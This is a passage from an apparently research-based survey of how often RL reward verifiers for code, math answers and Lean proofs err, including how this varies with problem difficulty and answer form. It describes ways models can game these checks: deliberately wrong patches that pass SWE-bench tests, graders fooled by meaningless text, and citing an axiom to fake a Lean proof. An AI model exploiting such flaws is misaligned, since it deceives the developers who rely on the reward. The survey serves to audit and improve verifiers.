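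| People | HardTests | 93 / 94 | 85 / 95 | 74 / 94 | 64 / 89 |

In every row, precision falls as the problems get harder. On the hardest problems, more than four-fifths of the small model's programs that passed TACO's tests were wrong. Using HardTests instead raised precision on those problems by 38 points, and He and colleagues give the largest gap as about 40 points. On the easiest problems, the two collections were about equally precise.

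The true positive rate shows no comparable trend. TACO's tests rejected about a quarter of GPT-4o's correct programs at every difficulty level. The share of correct programs they rejected rose clearly with difficulty only for programs written by humans.

HardTests has no such advantage on programs written by people. TACO was slightly more precise at the first three levels, although it also rejected more correct programs. He and colleagues suggest that weaker programmers more often write programs that are correct but slow, which large tests catch. Among wrong programs, 30.0% of those written by the three models they tested exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of those written by people.

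### Weaker tests or fewer correct programs?

Precision drops partly because correct programs are rarer on hard problems. The table shows how strong this effect is at the top level, where the same TACO tests had a precision of 18% on the small model's programs and 63% on GPT-4o's.

The published figures allow a comparison that removes the effect. For every correct program in the pool, a test suite accepts

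$$\text{TPR} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

wrong ones. Two suites that judge the same programs face the same number of correct and wrong ones, so dividing one suite's result by the other's gives the ratio of their false positive rates, whatever the solve rate. The next table applies this to TACO and HardTests. A value of 2 means that TACO accepted twice as many wrong programs. For the model it uses only the AtCoder problems, where He and colleagues ran all the programs on official tests. On Codeforces they submitted 50% of the model-written programs when the collections disagreed and only 5% when they agreed, which complicates the comparison.

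| Programs by | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on AtCoder | 0.22 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| People, on Codeforces | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

TACO's tests get worse on harder problems relative to HardTests, by a factor of 17 for the model's programs and 1.8 for people's. The rarity of correct answers can't explain this, because it affects both suites equally. But almost all of the change for the model's programs comes between the first and second difficulty levels, and TACO's figure at the first level may be low partly because it tends to reject programs in general.

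The results for the top level also rest on very little data. The AtCoder percentages are consistent with the small model having written only 15 correct programs. If that count is right, TACO accepted 50 programs, 13 of them correct, and HardTests accepted 24, 14 of them correct.

The ratio doesn't show whether HardTests also gets worse on harder problems, but the results on human-written programs hint at the absolute rates. If TACO's false positive rate on these programs were the same at level 1 and level 4+, the odds that a submission is correct would have to fall thirteenfold between the two, for instance from 50% correct to 7%. The same assumption for HardTests would require a fall of about sevenfold. Contestants do fail more often on hard problems, but they also choose which problems to attempt, so drops this large seem somewhat unlikely. It seems more likely that both suites accept a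 larger share of wrong programs on hard problems and that TACO's false positive rate rises faster.

Some of the decline depends on which model writes the tests. He and colleagues repeated their method on 500 AtCoder problems with different models writing the tests. Precision fell from 99.5% at level 1 to 84.2% at level 4 with GPT-4o, but only from 99.5% to 93.2% with the newer Claude Sonnet 4. A better model can therefore recover much of the lost precision, at least when trusted solutions are available to supply the outputs.

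The number of tests is a poor measure of their quality. When He and colleagues randomly deleted 60% of the official AtCoder tests, precision fell by only 0.63%, presumably because many of those tests catch the same mistakes. The same deletion lowered precision by 5.94% for HardTests, which averages 39 tests per problem.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Making tests stricter can also create false negatives. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) audited the final CodeContests tests from the AlphaCode project on 10,166 problems. The audit used up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem, drawn from contestants' submissions to real judges, for a total of 1.72 million. On more than 4,000 of the problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions.

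The hand-check of AlphaCode's accepted programs could hardly have revealed this. It drew on the 117 validation problems, which Li and colleagues had filtered for adequate tests. Nearly all of the 4,000 broken problems must be in the much larger training set, which they hadn't filtered this way. The check also covered only problems that the model had apparently solved, and these rarely include a problem whose tests reject nearly everything. The 4% figure is therefore a poor guide to the tests on the training problems.

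Wang and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. One is that many of the mutated tests were invalid. For example, a problem might ask for an order in which to do tasks when some must come before others, and guarantee that these dependencies never form a loop. Changing one number in a valid input can create a loop, which leaves the problem with no correct answer. Thirty correct programs may happen to print the same thing for such an input while other correct programs crash. Wang and colleagues checked 1.18 million generated tests against the stated constraints, and only 67.1% passed.

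The other cause was comparison with a single expected output. Ten tasks with no dependencies between them can be done in 3,628,800 correct orders, but the tests stored only one. Problems like this need a checker, a program that tests whether an output is valid. Wang and colleagues used a language model to write a checker for each problem and a separate program to reject invalid inputs.

At their worst, these are the broken tasks discussed earlier, on which a model can earn a reward only by being wrong.

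Even a well-designed suite can become too strict as it grows, because one faulty test is enough to reject a correct program. If each test has a 0.1% chance of rejecting a given correct program, independently of the others, a suite of 40 tests rejects about 4% of correct programs and a suite of 200 rejects about 18%. He et al. measured a small effect of this kind on human-written programs. Adding large and targeted tests to the small ones that GPT-4o wrote directly lowered the true positive rate from 94% to 93%, while raising average precision from 63% to 79%.

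It isn't always clear that such a rejection is a mistake. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added 430,215 correctness tests to contest problems. They note that when a previously accepted program fails a new test, the test may be invalid, the program's label may be wrong, or the problem may be unsuitable. They therefore filtered heavily, keeping 2,723 of the original 12,275 problems. They don't claim that the remaining problems are typical, and such a filter removes problems with ambiguous answers or few correct solutions.

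Another response is to reduce the penalty for failing a single test. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, assume that some generated tests will reject correct code no matter how they are filtered. They give a program 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the fraction it passes. A correct program that fails one faulty test out of 200 therefore receives about 0.0995, while a program that passes half the tests receives 0.05. The correct program still receives more, but it loses over nine-tenths of the 1.1 it should have earned.

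### Tests aimed at one program's mistake

Codeforces lets contestants "hack" each other's accepted programs by submitting an input that makes them fail. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) automates this. It gives a language model a program that passed the existing tests but failed the official ones. The model reads the program, runs it on small inputs to check for suspected bugs, and writes a generator for an input meant to make it fail. A separate program checks that the input meets the problem's constraints, and a trusted solution computes the correct output.

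Shi and colleagues compared test collections on 2,000 problems, half of which accept more than one answer. They first removed invalid tests and repaired the checkers, so the differences mainly reflect how well the remaining tests catch mistakes.

| Collection | Wrong programs accepted, one-answer problems | Wrong programs accepted, multiple-answer problems |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 24% | 22% |
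| HardTests | 21% | 25% |
| TACO | 16% | 15% |
| CodeContests+ | 14% | 16% |
| CodeContests+ with hacks added | 4% | 4% |

These are false positive rates, unlike Li and colleagues' figures. HardTests has a higher rate than TACO, which fits its weaker results on human programs in its own audit. The 4% rate in the final row may be too low, because Shi and colleagues built their hacks from wrong programs in the same collection they used for scoring. A new kind of mistake might get through more often.

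The best attacker, DeepSeek V3.2, broke 65% of the target programs, but only 24% with its reasoning turned off. Every target was known to be wrong, so even a strong model that could read the code failed to break about a third of them. A test generator that has never seen the program presumably has a harder task.

Shi and colleagues also rescored several models with the added tests. DeepSeek V3.2's single-attempt pass rate fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, and Qwen3-32B's, without reasoning, fell from 51.0% to 47.5%. If the newly rejected programs were all wrong, they made up 2% of DeepSeek's previously accepted programs and 7% of Qwen's. They also made up about 9% of DeepSeek's wrong programs and 7% of Qwen's, which reverses the order. The results of Stroebl and colleagues and of Iyengar differ in the same way.

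The collections that reject more wrong programs also tend to reject more programs labeled correct. On one-answer problems, the original CodeContests tests rejected 1.0% of the programs labeled correct, CodeContests+ rejected 4.0%, and CodeContests+ with hacks added rejected 4.1%. Shi and colleagues argue that the extra rejections expose bugs the official judges missed. Experts inspected 600 of the hacks and found all of them valid, which supports the argument, but most of the extra rejections come from other tests.

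In this study, problem difficulty mattered mainly for the checking programs. In fewer than 5% of cases, the models couldn't write a correct one, and human experts had to write or fix it by hand. Shi and colleagues say these were mostly problems rated above 2000 on Codeforces. In some, the input must have a property that is very hard to verify, such as containing a route that visits every node of a graph exactly once. In others, deciding whether an output is valid means solving a second hard problem.

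### Tests written for one repair

Tests in software repositories are harder to audit than contest tests because there is usually one reference patch instead of hundreds of labeled submissions, and no official judge to consult. SWE-bench Verified, the best-known benchmark built from repositories, contains 500 reported issues from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the issue and the project's code, writes a patch, and passes if the project's tests succeed, including those that came with the developers' own fix. The developers wrote those tests to check that fix, not to judge every possible one.

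When the benchmark was released, 93 Python developers reviewed its tasks, but many faulty tests evidently remained. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that when OpenAI retired the benchmark in February 2026, it said 59.4% of failed tasks had flawed tests.

OpenAI's figure means that three-fifths of the failed tasks were broken, not three-fifths of the benchmark. If models had failed 30% of the tasks, for example, the broken ones among them would make up about 18% of the benchmark. Broken tasks are concentrated among the failures, so the figure overstates the rate for the whole benchmark, and most of the flaws are probably tests that reject correct work. The figure is therefore mainly relevant to false negatives and the interpretation of low scores, and it gives little evidence about how often a repository's tests reward a wrong patch.

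To look for tests that accept wrong patches, Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write patches for each task that were meant to be incorrect but still pass the tests, then ran them in the project's own testing environment. If none passed, Rajan gave the model the failures and had it try again, for up to three rounds. At least one patch passed on 14 of 49 tasks (29%), nine in the first round and five in later rounds. On R2E-Gym, a collection of repository tasks for training, a single attempt succeeded on 4 of the 16 tasks where the test could be completed.

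Because the samples are small, the underlying rate could be from about 18% to 42% on SWE-bench Verified and from 10% to 49% on R2E-Gym. All 14 vulnerable tasks came from two projects, Django and Astropy. Running the tests confirmed that the patches pass, but the only evidence that they are wrong is that the model was asked to write wrong patches.

The results show how a model could exploit the tests if it tried, but not how often an honest attempt would be wrong and still pass. SWE-ABS, a project that Rajan cites, comes closer to measuring that. It strengthened the SWE-bench Verified tests and reran coding agents' patches that had passed the original tests, and 19.71% failed. The new tests may have rejected some of those patches by mistake, for the same reasons that apply to contest problems.

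Using the published results of 134 submissions to the benchmark, Rajan also found that models score 25.6 points higher on the 14 vulnerable tasks than on the other 35. Among tasks that the developers had rated as equally difficult, the gap is 14.1 points (reported 95% confidence interval 11.8 to 16.5), and 123 of the 134 submissions show it.

That interval is much too narrow as a statement about tasks in general. All 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks, so adding more submissions reduces the uncertainty about models but not the uncertainty about which tasks happened to be in the sample. Suppose pass rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 points. The standard error of a difference between 14 tasks and 35 tasks is then

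$$35 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{14} + \frac{1}{35}} \approx 11 \text{ points}$$

and a gap of 14 points could easily be chance. It could also have an innocent cause. Small, simple repairs may come with few tests, and a human rating with only a handful of levels may not fully separate them from more demanding ones. Models would then do better on the vulnerable tasks even if every passing patch were correct.

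Comparing tasks of equal rated difficulty removed almost half of the raw advantage, which means that the vulnerable tasks in this sample, those with lenient tests, tended to be the ones developers had rated as easier. The HardTests figures suggest the opposite for contests. Forty-nine tasks are too few to establish that lenient tests are more common on easier repository tasks, but the result is a reason not to assume that the contest trend holds for repositories.

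Correctness tests also miss other qualities that matter in a software project, such as speed. Chambon and colleagues cite SWE-fficiency, a benchmark where the task is to make real repositories run faster. Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches passed the correctness tests 81% of the time but achieved only 4.1% of the speedup that experts did. If the reward had depended only on those tests, most of these patches would have counted as successes.

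### Repairing repository tests

The obvious remedy for a lenient test suite is to have a model write more tests. Rajan tried this on 11 tasks with low quality scores. The first version of the system wrote tests meant to block the known wrong patches and used a language model to judge whether each test would work. By that measure, it repaired 10 of the 11 tasks.

Rajan then ran eight of the approved tests. One worked, six failed on the correct patch, and one couldn't run as written. The judge had identified what each test was for but missed the mistakes in the faulty ones. One test expected Django's `escape` function to turn HTML codes back into ordinary characters, but the function does the reverse. Another passed the same argument to a function twice, which makes Python stop with an error.

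The improved version ran every new test on the correct patch before asking the judge. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, the correct patch failed 65 (61.9%). The system repaired only 3 of the 11 tasks when it discarded these tests without replacing them, and 9 when it wrote replacements. A plain request for more tests worked as well as a prompt for different kinds of tests, so most of the gain came from trying again.

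The 61.9% comes from a few tasks in two projects and one test-writing model, and a newer model would probably do better. A more lasting problem is that the check uses a single correct patch. A new test can depend on an incidental detail of that patch, such as the name of a helper function or the exact wording of an error message, and reject a different patch that fixes the issue just as well. Contest projects reduce this risk by running new tests on several correct programs, up to eight for HardTests and 30 for CodeContests. The system also relied on the language model to judge whether a test would catch the wrong patch, without running any code. Some of the nine repaired tasks may therefore be too strict, and others may still be too lenient.

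### Which audits measure a trend

Of these audits, only the one by He and colleagues reports error rates at several levels of difficulty. It supports the claim that weak contest tests accept more wrong programs on harder problems, even after accounting for the rarity of correct ones, but not that they also reject more correct programs. Its results at the hardest level depend on a handful of successes by the weakest model. The difficulty levels also reflect human judgment, so the trend may not hold for problems with a low solve rate.

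The audits by Li, Wang and Shi and their colleagues measure how often tests err across whole collections. They show that errors are common and that better tests remove many of them, but their averages don't show whether the error rate changes with difficulty. OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that models failed, which is a kind of difficulty, but without a matching rate for solved tasks it can't show a trend either. Rajan's sample gives a hint of a trend in the opposite direction.

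Another indirect check is whether training with better tests helps most on hard problems, as might be expected if weak rewards do the most damage there. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the same set of problems with the old tests and with their own. On LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of contest problems, the better tests added 0.7 points on easy problems, 2.6 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. Shi and colleagues trained a smaller model and compared CodeContests+ with their hacked version. Single-attempt scores didn't change on easy problems and rose by 7.4 points on medium ones and 2.0 on hard ones. Both studies found the largest gains on medium problems, but a model that seldom solves hard problems has little room to gain from any reward, and both studies sorted only the evaluation problems by difficulty, not the training problems.

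## Audits of answer matching and answer keys

Checking a final answer is usually much simpler than testing a program. The matcher compares the model's answer with a reference answer and doesn't need to solve the problem, so a problem that takes an expert a week can still be trivial to check if the answer is 17. Difficulty can still make the reward less reliable indirectly, because harder problems may have answers that are awkward to compare, their answer keys may contain more mistakes, and models may guess the right answer more often than they derive it.

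### From a response to a verdict

An answer matcher extracts the final answer, normalizes it and compares it with the reference answer. Many matchers compare the two by converting them into expressions for SymPy, a Python algebra library, and checking whether their difference is zero, so 0.5 matches 1/2.

Extraction can fail when a response contains several values. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* tested Math-Verify, a popular open-source matcher from Hugging Face, on ten responses that mentioned the right value in their prose without marking it as the final answer, and Math-Verify accepted all ten. These are errors only if the task requires a marked answer, but a model that mentions many candidate values could benefit from such leniency. The matcher must also parse the reference answer, and the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that parsing can change the expression,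 so a correct answer key may become wrong before the matcher uses it.

The equivalence test is the hardest step. The second and third examples below come from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), and the fourth comes from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026).

| Reference answer | Correct response | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
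| (2, ∞) | *x* > 2 | One is an interval, the other an inequality |
| π/4 | 45° | The units differ |
| C(*n*, 4) | *n*(*n*−1)(*n*−2)(*n*−3)/24 | One uses special notation for combinations |
| −4*n*i | −4i*n* | The order and the typesetting of i differ |

A matcher that receives only the two answers cannot settle some comparisons, however good its algebra is, because they depend on information in the question. For example, (2, 5) could be an interval or a point, and √(*a*²) equals *a* if the problem restricts *a* to positive values, but not in general.

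### Correct answers that matchers reject

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four training collections and gathered 8,000 responses from models of different strengths. GPT-4o labeled each response by comparing it with the reference answer, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The table shows the true positive rates of three rule-based matchers on responses by the largest reasoning model in the study, a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1.

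| Matcher | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% |

On average across the four collections, the matchers accepted between 86% and 93% of correct responses. VERL's matcher, which mostly compares strings, did worst. Precision was about 99% or higher everywhere.

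Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much larger figure in *TinyV*. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer more than 250,000 problems four times each and collected 226,000 responses with boxed answers that a rule-based matcher had rejected. Two language models then rechecked the responses, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. A manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake.

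The 38.5% is a share of rejections, although the abstract describes it as a share of all responses. The model wrote about a million responses. If nearly all the others were correct and accepted, the matcher rejected roughly 10% of correct responses, which is close to what Huang and colleagues found.

Xu and colleagues also found that the share of rejections that were mistaken was highest, at over 50%, in a collection of Chinese school problems. This doesn't necessarily mean the matcher works worse on school math, because the share also depends on how often the model is correct. Suppose the matcher rejects 10% of correct responses at every level of difficulty. If the model solves 90% of the easy problems, then out of 100 responses the matcher rejects 9 correct and 10 wrong ones, so 47% of its rejections are mistakes. If the model solves 30% of the hard problems, the matcher rejects 3 correct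 responses and 70 wrong ones, so only 4% are mistakes. A rejection is therefore more trustworthy on a hard problem, and an acceptance less so.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested matchers without labels by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a period or leaving a fraction unreduced. A matcher that rejects one of these rewrites is therefore wrong. Xin scored each matcher only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle.

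| Matcher | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Three-stage matcher using SymPy | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74%) |

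The two settings of Math-Verify gave different verdicts on half of the rewrites. The SymPy matcher never rejected a rewrite it could read, and failed only by returning no verdict. Acceptance rates ranged from 57.5% to 88.3% without the about 2,000 synthetic reference answers.

These percentages measure how matchers handle a chosen mix of rewrites, and models don't produce stray periods and line breaks in the same proportions. This probably explains why string matching did best here and worst in Huang and colleagues' study. A string normalizer handles extra spaces well but not correct answers in a different algebraic form. Xin's results are more useful for finding faults than for estimating how many correct responses a training run would lose, and most of those faults are unrelated to difficult mathematics.

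These errors also cluster by problem, which an average doesn't show. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the matcher's mistakes on eight responses to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of this. If a reference answer has an unusual form, the matcher may reject almost every correct response to that problem while rejecting almost none on other problems. An average true positive rate of 90% could therefore mean that the matcher never rewards a correct response on a tenth of the problems.

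### Wrong answers that matchers accept

A matcher with 99% precision on one dataset can have much lower precision on harder problems, where fewer responses are correct. Math-Verify's precision was lowest on Skywork-OR1, at 98.8%. If about two-thirds of the responses were correct, which roughly fits the other published figures, the matcher accepted about 2% of the wrong ones. At a solve rate of 1%, a matcher with the same error rates would have a precision of about 30%. The 2% estimate is based on very few responses, and GPT-4o may have mislabeled some of them, but even a much lower rate would matter when correct answers are this rare.

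Some false positives are predictable. Xin's SymPy matcher treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000, presumably to allow for rounding. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was below 10,000, and accepted every one it gave a verdict on when the reference answer was 10,000 or more. At a million, the same tolerance would allow an error of 100. The other three matchers rejected all the off-by-one answers. Being off by one is a common mistake in counting problems, whose answers can be very large, so a flaw like this could reward wrong answers in real attempts. It would not affect problems from the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

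Matchers may also accept more wrong answers when the answers are complicated. Aggarwal and colleagues collected model responses to problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They sampled 200 cases in which Math-Verify disagreed with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, with 100 in each direction, and kept the 168 on which two human annotators agreed. The published precision and true positive rate imply that Math-Verify accepted 93 of these answers, of which 88 were wrong, and rejected the other 75, of which 70 were correct.

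The sample was balanced by design, so it doesn't show how common either error is. Rule-based matchers are usually described as rejecting too many correct answers but almost never accepting a wrong one, and the sample shows that this description is based mainly on short answers.

A language model can handle more forms of answer than a rule-based matcher. When Huang and colleagues had a small model, trained for the purpose, recheck the answers that Math-Verify had rejected on Skywork-OR1, the true positive rate rose from 88% to 98% and precision stayed at 98%. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model-based matcher accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500. They also report that in Huang and colleagues' tests, model-based matchers that write out their reasoning were fooled by simple patterns, such as meaningless text, in up to 77.9% of cases. Those that only give a verdict were much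 more robust.

### Difficulty or the form of the answer

All three matchers in Huang and colleagues' table did worst on Skywork-OR1, which the paper calls challenging. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues suggest that only the stronger models solve the more complex problems, whose answers are harder to match. A weak model's correct answers would then come mostly from problems with simple answers, so testing a matcher on them would make it look better than it is.

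Both trends are consistent with problem difficulty affecting matchers only through the form of the answer. The same three matchers accepted 35% to 58% of correct responses on a collection of general science questions, whose answers are less uniform. AIME problems are harder than most school problems, but their answers are much easier to compare than an interval or a sentence.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of an answer's form more directly. Half of its 2,000 responses are correct, and the set is divided equally among four answer types. The table shows the accuracy of Math-Verify and of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, when both had the reference answer.

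| Matcher | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 86% | 76% | 55% | 52% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98% | 95% | 99% | 91% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so Math-Verify was almost useless on the last two types, which it wasn't designed for. Accuracy also varied across finer categories of answer. GPT-4o judged 98% of responses correctly when the answer was a set, but only 78% when it was an equation.

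VerifyBench also has a harder version, on which gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 96% to 88% and that of Qwen3-32B, another open model, from 96% to 72%. Yan and colleagues built it by having five language models judge each response and keeping the responses on which the models split three to two. The items are hard in that language models disagree about the verdict, but the problems themselves could be easy, so the drops don't measure the effect of problem difficulty. Qwen3-32B was also one of the five judges, which was bound to lower its score.

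Math-Verify's accuracy rose from 67% on the standard set to 76% on the harder set. The increase probably reflects its tendency to reject responses, since only 29% of the responses in the harder set are correct. A program that rejected everything would score 71% on that set, compared with 50% on the standard set. Yan and colleagues attribute the harder set's large share of wrong responses to bigger models' tendency to accept wrong answers.

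Language models grade much more accurately when they have the reference answer. When Yan and colleagues withheld it, most of the models lost between 5 and 19 points of accuracy on the standard set, and Qwen3-32B fell from 96% to 79%. This helps explain why difficulty had such a clear effect in the study by Zhou and colleagues, where graders had no reference answers. Without one, a grader has to work out the answer or find the error, and both are harder on harder problems.

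A training comparison by Aggarwal and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained the same small model on two collections, using either Math-Verify or gpt-oss-120b to check answers and assign rewards. On DeepScaleR, where most answers are numbers or simple expressions, the average benchmark score was 28.7 with Math-Verify and 30.5 with gpt-oss-120b. On their own collection of problems with complicated answers, the average was 16.3 with Math-Verify and 31.8 with gpt-oss-120b. The comparison somewhat favors gpt-oss-120b because it also produced the reference answers for the second collection, but the difference in answer matching probably explains much of a gap this large.

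These audits suggest that when the reference answer is correct, a matcher's reliability depends more on the form of the answer than on the difficulty of the problem. They don't rule out a separate effect of difficulty, since that would require comparing easy and hard problems with the same kind of answer. Difficulty and answer form may often be related, because advanced problems more often ask for a formula or a function. A developer can reduce this overlap by choosing hard problems with numerical answers, but the model would then train only on that kind of problem.

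### Wrong answer keys

A problem with a wrong reference answer is one of the broken tasks described earlier. Reference answers can be wrong on easier problems too. Gupta and Joshi cite studies that found errors in 11% of the reference solutions for HumanEval and in 62% of a sample of database-query problems. In another study, researchers tried to create wrong reference answers from a model's rejected responses, but 16.4% of those responses were correct. They had been rejected because the original key was incomplete or the matcher had missed an equivalent answer.

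Answer keys for harder problems probably contain more errors, because fewer people can check them and the solutions have more steps where mistakes can occur. To measure this, experts would need to re-solve a random sample of problems at each difficulty level. Checking only the problems that models fail would exaggerate the error rate, because problems with wrong keys, like other broken tasks, are overrepresented among the unsolved ones.

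A wrong answer key does more harm when models are likely to produce the same wrong answer. If someone mistypes 4,817 as 4,871, a model will rarely give the mistyped answer, so the problem is mostly wasted. But if the key's error is an easy one to make, the model is likely to make it too and be rewarded for it.

### Keys made by majority vote

If nobody knows the answer, researchers can sample several responses from a model and use the most common answer as the key. This method tends to turn the model's most tempting mistakes into reference answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyze it for problems with two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that one response is correct and *m* the number of responses, which is odd to avoid ties. The probability that the sample's majority differs from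 the answer the model favors overall is at most

$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

This shrinks quickly as *m* grows, so more sampling gives a more stable key. But when ρ is below one half, the key converges to a wrong answer. If the model is right 40% of the time, a key based on one response is wrong 60% of the time. With 15 responses, the majority is wrong about 79% of the time, and with 65 responses, about 95%. Strong agreement among responses doesn't identify good keys either, because a consistently wrong model produces as much agreement as a consistently right one.

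Most math problems have many possible wrong answers, which makes voting safer. A correct answer that appears in 20% of responses still wins unless one particular wrong answer appears more often.

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that majority votes were wrong much more often on harder problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the majority was wrong on 25.85% of the questions in MATH-500 and 73.33% of those in AIME 2024. The AIME figure is 22 of only 30 questions, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 86%, but the gap between the two sets is still too large to be chance.

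This is the clearest link between difficulty and wrong answer keys in these studies, but it depends on the model as much as on the problems. The study's models have one to four billion parameters, and one of them solved only 8% of AIME 2024 before training. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, o3 solved 86% of the same competition, so its majority answers would be right far more often. Majority voting can therefore provide good keys for problems that a model usually solves, but it becomes unreliable on problems that are harder for it, where a new source of correct answers would be most useful.

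The share of correct rewards makes these keys look better than they are. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose, for example, that 16 responses contain one wrong answer four times, the correct answer twice, and ten other wrong answers once each. The most common answer becomes the key, so the verifier rewards four wrong responses and no correct ones. It also correctly rejects the ten other wrong responses, so 10 of its 16 verdicts are right, even though its precision is zero and its Youden index is about −0.29.

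Majority voting also requires comparing the answers with one another. Aggarwal and colleagues used it to make answer keys for problems that gpt-oss-120b had written. They sampled eight answers per problem from the same model and had it judge every pair for equivalence. The judgments were sometimes inconsistent, with the first answer judged equivalent to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third. The researchers resolved these cases with a fixed rule and kept a problem only if at least five of the eight answers agreed. After all their filters, 248,748 of the 382,920 problems remained. Such a filter removes many problems on which the model's answers vary, likely including the hardest ones, but keeps those on which the model repeats the same mistake.

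Liao and colleagues use outside evidence to try to correct such false majorities. A language model turns each response's reasoning into a short Python program, and the response gets extra votes if the program's output matches its answer. Suppose 20 responses answer 12 and 10 answer 15, and the programs confirm one of the first group and eight of the second. If a confirmed response counts as five votes, 12 receives 24 votes and 15 receives 42, so the minority answer becomes the key.

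According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the responses that this check confirmed were correct. Using the check to add votes still improved training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding every unconfirmed response made the results worse. Even a poor check can help if it is more likely to confirm a correct response than a wrong one and doesn't determine the outcome alone.

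### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer matcher gives the full reward to a response that guesses correctly. Let *p* be the probability that the model solves a problem by valid reasoning, and *g* the probability that it gives the right answer anyway when its reasoning fails. Among responses with the right answer, the share with invalid reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,g}{p + (1-p)\,g}$$

The precision calculation also applies here, with lucky guesses in place of false positives. On a multiple-choice question with ten options, *g* is about 10%. About 9% of the model's right answers are guesses if it can derive the answer half the time, and 91% are if it can derive the answer 1% of the time. On an AIME problem, a blind guess among 1,000 numbers is right 0.1% of the time, so at a *p* of 1%, only 9% of right answers are guesses. Real guesses are right more often than blind ones because some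 answers are more likely than others.

Hard problems can have answers that are easy to guess. An olympiad problem may ask for every function that satisfies some equation, and a contestant who tries the simplest candidates often finds the only solution, *f*(*x*) = *x*, within a minute. The hard part is proving that there are no others. A matcher that receives only the final answer rewards a correct guess without checking the proof.

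Aggarwal and colleagues found some evidence of this in SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. They tested models on math and engineering questions whose answers are mathematical objects, with and without the options. The last column shows how much of their original score the models lose without the options.

| Model | With options | Without options | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
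| o3 | 69.1% | 57.2% | 17% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.3% | 53.7% | 22% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.8% | 25.8% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 4.3% | 65% |

(The paper's text gives 62.9% for o3 and 55.6% for Qwen3-235B without options, but in its results table these are averages over a wider set of problems.)

The share lost is largest for the models that do worst on the questions, as the formula predicts. For Llama-3.2-3B, random guessing among ten options would more than account for the difference. For o3, it would account for only about 4 of the 12 points, so the options must also help stronger models in some other way. Aggarwal and colleagues describe an example in which Qwen3-235B worked backward from the options to find the right answer to a question about group representations. Without the options, it made a false assumption and reached the wrong answer.

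The last column probably overstates how many right answers came from invalid reasoning. Working backward from the options can be valid, and some of the loss may come from correct open-ended answers that the judge marked wrong. The comparison also measures the effect of the options without any check of the reasoning itself.

Replacing multiple-choice questions with open ones makes lucky guesses rarer, but it often produces the complicated answers that matchers handle badly. Asking for a number avoids both problems only if the number is hard to guess. If a problem's answer is easy to guess and its difficulty lies in the argument, changing the answer format doesn't help, and the verifier has to check the argument.

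## Audits of proof checking, by formal checkers and by grading models

When a model writes its proof in Lean, the difficulty of the theorem has almost no effect on how reliable the check is. Lean's kernel applies the same rules to a thousand-line proof as to a two-line one. If it never accepts an invalid proof, the false positive rate is zero and precision is 100% at any solve rate. The reward can still be wrong if someone misstated the theorem. A grading model, which reads proofs in ordinary language, can also misjudge the proof itself.

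### What the kernel guarantees

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that when a theorem passes, the kernel has accepted a proof of the formal statement, using the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. An axiom is a claim that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's logic has three standard axioms, and any others weaken the guarantee. For example, if a problem file declares the theorem itself as an axiom, a model can "prove" it by citing the axiom. A simple command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, so this kind of cheating is easy to detect.

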